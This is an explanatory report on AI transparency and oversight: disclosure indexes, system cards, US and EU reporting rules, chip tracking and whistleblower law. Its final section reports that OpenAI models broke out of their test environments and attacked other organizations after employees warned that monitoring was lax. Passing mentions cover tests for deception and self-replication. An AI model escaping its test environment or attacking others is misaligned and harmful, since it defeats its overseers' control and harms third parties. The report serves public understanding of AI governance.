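These averages are not directly comparable, because the method changed both times. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same questions but asked companies to file their own reports. Companies used the reports to publish facts they had never published before, which added about 14 points to the average score, or two-thirds of the apparent rise.

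For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also changed the questions. They kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several of the others stricter. For example, describing a language model's abilities as broadly as "text generation" no longer earns a point. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, filed no report, so the researchers again had to search for public information, this time with help from an AI agent. Companies that filed reports scored about twice as high as those that did not. Filing let them add new facts, but companies willing to file may also be more open to begin with.

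The mix of companies also changed. The four that the index scored for the first time in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged under 22 points, and the top scorer of 2024, an open research collaboration called BigCode, was no longer included. Among the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower, and the average fell from about 55 to 49. The title of Stanford HAI's announcement of the new edition, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), therefore fits most of these companies, but the 17-point drop in the overall average greatly overstates their decline. Stricter questions may also explain part of the smaller drop among the nine.

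Better evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing some facts they used to publish. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers approached filed a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

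### The subjects companies avoid

Training data has been among the most opaque subjects in every edition. In 2025 companies earned an average of 15 percent of the available points for describing its size, languages and subject matter and for giving outsiders access to it. They earned 26 percent for computing and 25 percent for information on how people use their models. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computing their final training run took. Only they gave a cost, about $10 million for IBM's model and $7 million to $8 million for Writer's. The leading developers build far more expensive models, and Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing.

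Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

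The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This fits the unraveling argument, because corporate buyers are better able than consumers to read a technical report and ask about its gaps. The type of customer cannot be the whole explanation, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39. The high scorers may lose less by disclosing their methods, because those methods are less useful to the companies building the strongest models.

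### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised its lead on common benchmarks, but published no system card with it. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The newsletter Transformer noted that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) about three weeks after it released the preview. In the card, the company promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and it published a longer report in late June. Bankston, a governance expert, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model was generally available. Google's statement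 in the card fits the second explanation better. But people were already using the preview, so they were exposed to its risks before they could read about them.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. Much of the dispute is about whether releasing a preview counts as deploying a model. If it doesn't, Google's timing is easier to defend. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, and to publish safety results on a fixed schedule.

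Other companies have also fallen short. Nolan described Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That is a fair reason to test a weaker model less, but it lets the developer decide which models to report on.

Google's practice appears to have improved since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated November 18, 2025, the day of the model's release, and cards for many smaller models up to August 2026. But most of the dates show when Google last updated a card, so the list does not show whether every card was published on time.

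### Company rules on research papers

Research papers can reveal the methods behind the finished products that system cards describe. Google has a particular reason to be careful about publishing them, because its researchers published the Transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI then built the GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, that the lab had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some of the researchers said managers were most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models.

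The embargo is a fairly ordinary way to protect a lead, and the research can still be published after six months. Holding back unflattering comparisons would be harder to justify. A paper showing that Gemini fails more often than a rival model reveals little about how to build either one, and customers and regulators would want to read it. But the account comes from unnamed researchers, and outsiders cannot tell how many papers a company has withheld.

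### Can companies publish safety facts without the recipe?

In its answers to the index, Google gave the fullest defense of withholding information. It argued that disclosing the exact amount of training compute, along with the model's size and architecture and a summary of the data, could let competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned of data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful material in the sources a developer trains on. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with a standard sentence saying the information was proprietary.

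Poisoning is a real danger if a company lists the exact websites it uses, but it is a poor reason for withholding the share of training text in each language, which Google also did not disclose. The argument about compute concerns several figures taken together, so it does not show that any one of them would reveal much. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start with one figure, the compute used to train each model, since they already know it. Rivals would learn less from a total published after the release than from the compute breakdown that worried Charnock and colleagues.

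Most facts about safety reveal little about how to build a model. For internal models, Charnock and colleagues sort the facts worth disclosing into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A company could report in each of these areas without publishing its training method. It could also say how much its tests overlapped with its training data without releasing the data. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Anthropic and Google, even described how they guard their models against theft. Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level weakens security little, if at all.

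The separation is not complete, though. Auditors may need the training data, which is also part of the recipe. Publishing the exact prompts from a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons would let other researchers repeat the test, but might also help someone trying to build a weapon. Companies can share such evidence only with outside evaluators or regulators and still publish a summary of the results.

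### What a system card tells its readers

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of five leading developers and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections. OpenAI reported test attacks on the model by several outside groups, assessments of biological and cyber risks, tests for deception and flattery, and the model's safeguards. Readers of such a card learn which dangers the company looked for, what it found and who else tested the model, but they depend on the company's choice of tests and usually cannot repeat them. In the 2025 index, only IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk tests.

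*AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90 percent, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Developers also emphasize different topics. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's card for Llama 4 covered the model's environmental footprint. A reader who wants to compare the two models on one risk may therefore find no matching test.

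Audits from 2026 suggest that the contents of a model card depend mostly on which developer wrote it. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 cards for models that write code on 20 criteria for ethical sourcing, such as whether the people behind the training data had consented to its use. Models in the same family differed by at most 0.65 points, while family averages ranged from 0.87 for OpenAI's gpt-oss to 2.58 for BigCode. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety language in cards for models anyone can download also clustered by developer, and that some widely used models had thin cards. Many cards also did not name the other models used to write training text or rate answers for the new model, so readers could not trace flaws it might have inherited.

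A card written at release also cannot describe how people will use the model. Some companies report on use separately. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 described misuse the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) praises such case studies as more specific than general warnings about AI, and useful to governments, security teams and other developers. Anthropic's case studies cover only the misuse it detected, so they cannot show how common misuse is.

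## What regulators can see of the AI supply chain

A system card describes a model, but most people use models inside other products, which also need cloud services, data centers and chips. Together, these make up the AI supply chain. Each company deals mainly with its own suppliers and customers, under contracts that limit what it may share. Regulators see little of the chain unless a law requires reporting or a company volunteers information.

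### From a hospital to a chip

In one common arrangement, a hospital buys software for summarizing doctors' notes. The software company rents Anthropic's model, Claude, through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon runs Claude in its data centers, on chips that it designed or bought from Nvidia.

| Link | The buyer can see | The supplier can see | A US regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
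| Application | Features, price and privacy terms, perhaps the model's name | The hospital's notes, its own instructions to the model, error records | How the companies handle patient data, if health officials ask |
| Model | System card, test scores, price | Training data, internal tests, known faults | Published documents, and what the developer volunteers |
| Cloud | Region, bill, security certificates | Who rents which chips, and for how long | Contracts and records, after a formal demand |
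| Data center | Usually nothing below the region | Location, power supply, installed chips | Building permits and power connections, mostly in local files |
| Chip | The type, if the cloud company names it | The first buyer and the delivery address | Export license applications and customs records |

A hospital that uses AI software may not learn which model the software runs on. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor confirmed this after a user spotted Kimi's name in the software's traffic.

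Some of the barriers protect people's privacy. Amazon promises Bedrock customers that model developers cannot see their text, so Anthropic never receives the hospital's notes, but it also cannot see how Claude fails on them unless the software company reports it. Further down the supply chain, secrecy more often serves commercial interests. Data center developers commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so a planning office can know a project's power demand but be unable to tell residents who is behind it.

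A fault lower in the AI supply chain can look like a fault in the model. In August and September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers than usual and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic traced the problems to three faults in the systems that ran Claude, two of them on Google's chips. It said its privacy controls, which limit engineers' access to conversations, had slowed the investigation. A hospital using Claude would have seen only the odd answers, and a regulator would have had to rely on the account Anthropic chose to publish.

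### The American reporting rule

The US government's main attempt to learn more about the AI supply chain began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or owning very large computing clusters. These models have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

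The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information to judge whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department reasoned that makers of military equipment and security software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were, and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. Relying on the act meant the administration didn't need a vote in Congress, but the next president could cancel the order that imposed the requirement.

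Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model is before training it, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Companies had to report a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the total for GPT-3, or 10²³ if they had trained it mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any cluster in a single data center that had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

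On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed requiring regular reports in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). The draft raised the connection speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share one data center. Every quarter, a company would have emailed Commerce about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. The company would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions.

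Those questions had to cover the company's training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected the training and the weights against attack, and the results of its safety tests. Some of the tests checked whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. Commerce would have kept the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds.

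### What companies objected to

Industry groups asked Commerce for fewer reports and better protection of their contents, but did not ask it to drop the reporting requirement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the technology trade association CCIA, proposed annual or semiannual ones. Commerce had estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and both groups called that far too low. They may well have been right, since the reports needed input from engineers, lawyers and forecasters. But 333 hours is about two months of one employee's time, and a company that can afford 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips could handle ten times as much.

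The complaint about email was stronger. Another trade association, SIIA (2024), pointed out that anyone who got into the inbox could read a company's encrypted attachments if the password had arrived in a separate email. Commerce was proposing to collect in one place the locations of the country's largest AI clusters and the measures protecting its most valuable models. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the answers exempt from public-records requests, and SIIA asked Commerce to clarify whether they would be. The Defense Production Act already restricted publication, so Commerce would have given up little by making the exemption explicit.

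SIIA also warned that Commerce might collect more information than it could use. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat this as a general problem for AI regulation. They assume that regulators have limited expertise as well as limited access to information, and urge governments to build up their capacity quickly. A longer questionnaire would improve regulators' access to information but not their expertise.

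Others wanted the rule to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked for fuller reporting of safety tests and a chip registry to track large collections of hardware.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order the same day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's order among dozens of canceled orders, but does not list the older order that delegates the Defense Production Act's survey powers to Commerce. The department therefore probably still has the power to collect these reports, although it is no longer instructed to do so.

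### Would the reports have given early warning?

Supporters of compute reporting argue that a company must assemble its chips before it can train a model, and that it can estimate the size of a training run in advance. A government that knew a large run was coming could prepare its tests before the model existed.

Under the proposed timetable, Commerce could have received six months' notice of a training run or none. A company that on April 15 was planning a run for mid-October would have reported it six months ahead. But a company that decided on April 16 to start training on May 1 would not have had to report until July 15. On a cluster just large enough to require reporting, that run could have finished around the end of May, and the detailed answers might not have reached Commerce until mid-August. Few companies commit to a run of that size in two weeks, so the usual notice would have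 been longer. A company building a new cluster would also have had to report it.

Cheaper training is a more serious problem. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds, and events soon supplied an argument. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which rivaled leading American models on many benchmarks. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took

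6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek was outside the rule's reach anyway, but an American company could have trained the same model without reporting it. The gap also widens with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today needs only an eighth as much in two years.

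A company can use even less computing by building on someone else's model. On the day Trump revoked the order, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step. DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, to train smaller models from other developers. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training that model took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Even with the computing Alibaba used to train the original model, the total would be far below the threshold.

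The draft rule counted this kind of further training as "training", but it did not specify whether a company should include the computing used to train the base model. CCIA complained that the definition of a training run was unclear, and this ambiguity could change a company's total considerably. Cursor has said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2.

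Compute reports would therefore have been most useful for spotting a new capability at the companies with the largest clusters, where it is likely to appear first. They would have given little warning when that capability spread to smaller developers. The Commerce Department could have lowered the thresholds as training became cheaper, but the rule would then have covered many more companies, most of them building nothing dangerous.

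### Voluntary testing in place of reports

After the revocation, the federal government relied on companies' cooperation. It worked with them mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center within the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which built on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that safeguards would not hide what the models could do.

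The CAISI agreements are better than the reporting rule in one respect, because CAISI's staff can run their own tests, whereas Commerce would have read about tests the companies ran. But the agreements cover only companies that choose to sign and models that already exist. The reporting rule would also have covered companies' plans, the location of their clusters and the custody of model weights.

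In June 2026 Trump added a second channel with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order rules out any mandatory license.

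A test of ability catches a model that hacks well but was trained with little compute, which a compute threshold would miss. But nobody can apply the test until the model exists. The 30 days are also counted back from the planned release to partners, so a company may already have been using the model internally for months.

The NSA's criteria are classified. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client note from the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. It also advised them to study the confidentiality terms before handing over a model, and noted that "trusted partners" with early access could gain an edge over competitors. Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but secrecy about the whole procedure is harder to justify. When the administration finished its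 voluntary framework in August, it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on September 10.

The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its AI vetting, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. These are the models a compute threshold is most likely to miss, so the exemption gives up much of the advantage of testing for ability.

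On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a further agreement with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. In early December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls a month later. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

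The government's testers have also come under political pressure. By November 2026, staff at the federal center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could speed up the response to a dangerous finding, but it could also make staff reluctant to report one that would embarrass an administration eager to promote American AI. Because the framework is secret and the tests are classified, outsiders would struggle to tell which was happening.

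### What cloud companies learn from their partners

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, can order companies to answer questions for a study even when it suspects no violation. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, its staff published their findings on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

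FTC staff found that the cloud companies that invested in AI developers had received equity in them or a share of their revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. Staff also found that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. Google, an investor in Anthropic, also sells competing models, so a rival may see parts of Anthropic's business that no regulator routinely sees.

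The study shows how much a formal demand can uncover and how quickly the findings become outdated. It did not require the companies to keep reporting. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and the next month Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The FTC would have to make another demand to learn what the new contracts contain. It could then publish only part of what it learned, because the law bars it from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

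### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The file covers the model's architecture and size, where the training data came from, how the developer trained and tested the model, and how much computing and energy this took. These details include most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

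Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of documents, enough to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. If the invented software company sold its product in Europe, it would learn the type and origin of Claude's training data, but it would have no right to the computing figures, and Anthropic could withhold trade secrets. The hospital would get no model file, though anyone can read the summary of training data that the Act requires developers to publish.

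The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations in training, rather than waiting for a quarterly deadline. DeepSeek-V3 would still have fallen below that threshold, which is a tenth of the American one. The Commission's guidelines also treat a company that modifies another company's model as a developer in its own right if the changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. By Cursor's figures, its work on Composer 2 would easily exceed that limit.

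The European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the EU AI Act on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most open models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Authorities receive the technical file only when they ask for it, so how much they see depends on how often they ask and whether their staff can judge the answers. The Act separately requires reports of serious incidents.

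### Where the chips go

Export controls let American officials see the first sale of an advanced AI chip to a restricted country, because the seller must apply for a license and name the buyer and the intended use. Officials have far more trouble finding out where the chip is a year later. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. Members of the smuggling network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

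The US government has changed its approach to tracing chips several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended export licensing to most of the world and attached security conditions to large foreign data centers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule, and published a list of warning signs of smuggling for sellers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that month, would require exported chips to carry a means of checking their location. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, on conditions that included requiring the buyer to screen its own customers.

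Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location because network congestion also causes delay. The method works best for confirming that a chip is where its owner claims, and it works only if the owner leaves the software running.

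Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, because a customer in one country can rent chips in another. Biden's 2023 order also called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' names, addresses and means of payment. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later. An order from Trump's first term on identity checks for foreign cloud customers remained in place, but it did not require reports on AI training. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce apply export controls to the remote use of chips.

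Cloud companies are well placed to make these checks because they already bill by the chip and the hour, and can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data. A customer can get around the checks by splitting the work among several providers or renting through shell companies. No single provider would then see a run large enough to report, and only an authority that received records from all of them could calculate the total.

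## Employee silence and whistleblower protection

Regulators who receive no reports from an AI company may still learn about it from its employees, who see failed tests and skipped precautions long before outsiders do. But employees sign contracts that limit what they may repeat, and the company can make them lose a lot of money if they speak.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI researchers receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests over time. Employees normally keep vested equity after leaving, but in May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take it back to keep former employees quiet. The blogger Willison (2024) quotes the report's central passage.

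OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement even years later, could lose all their vested equity, which Vox thought was likely worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide.

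The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled outsiders. If few former employees criticize a company, people may reasonably take that as a mildly good sign, but they would take it differently if they knew the company could punish critics financially. In the unraveling argument, buyers treat silence as bad news, but they can do this only if they know that someone has a reason to keep quiet.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. After Vox published its report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In his apology, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman said he had not known about the provision and should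 have. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the terms. The threat could still have done harm even though OpenAI never canceled any equity, because the company had no need to act against people who complied.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their promise not to criticize it. The exceptions were those to whom OpenAI had made the same promise.

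### The "Right to Warn" letter and the securities complaint

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
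2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. The signatories conceded part of this point by agreeing that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

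In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to it, including through confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays for successful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

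The SEC rule helps an employee who thinks the company has deceived its investors. It does little for one who thinks a model is dangerous, unless the company has also misled investors about the danger.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, but not those who report serious dangers that are legal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that California's general law protects employees only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but its protections for employees of private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud.

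Whistleblower laws that protect reports of legal violations work fairly well in industries with detailed safety rules. An airline mechanic who sees a skipped inspection can usually name the regulation that required it. American law has few such rules for AI, so an engineer who thinks a company is monitoring its models too loosely may be right about the danger but have no violation to report. New York's general whistleblower law is an exception because it also covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

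### What California's SB 53 protects

California addressed part of this gap in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The whistleblower provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, along with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to investigate.

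Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

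LawAI points out that nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees under SB 53. Stolen model weights can be part of a critical safety incident, so a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only a few members of the safety team. Employees outside the group can still report violations of the law, including several new ones that SB 53 created. For example, any employee may report to the government that a large developer has not followed its published safety plan or has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

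An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made a report every month, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter, except that a report isn't shared with any officer or director it accuses. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is critical overall but praises the internal channel and the duty to tell employees their rights. The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI considers the retaliation penalty too small to matter to such companies, although an employee's lawsuit could cost them more.

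### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, traced the narrower wording to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the law passed, but could not establish who had asked for them. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the details. The experts advising the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too, as laws for the aviation, car and rail industries already do.

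Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and insiders revealing trade secrets. Gandhi thought protecting too many people would mean more people might use the law unfairly. But SB 53 protects only reports to the government or inside the company, so a contractor who wrote to the attorney general would reveal nothing to a competitor. The worry about trade secrets is therefore a better reason to limit who may receive reports than who may make them.

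SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks before harm occurs if their belief is reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. The San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits when it concludes that such warnings are protected only if they accurately predict catastrophe. A stronger objection is that the casualty threshold is too high. An employee who reasonably expects a model to injure 40 people has no protection under the catastrophic risk provision, and few engineers could estimate casualties that precisely.

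SB 53 would also have been of limited use to someone in Kokotajlo's position. The law bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not specifically address vested equity or explicitly protect people who speak to the public.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect employees who report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It does not require a danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying the same standard to government employees have not required a catastrophe.

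The bill covers current employees, former employees and contractors. They could take concerns to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. A worker who won a retaliation case would get the job back and twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights, and companies could not force the dispute into private arbitration first. The bill also bans retaliation in "post-employment" terms, and that ban would probably cover a threat to a former employee's equity.

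According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in the Senate health, education, labor and pensions committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

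### The unheeded warnings at OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organizations that summer (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). In emails that the Times saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

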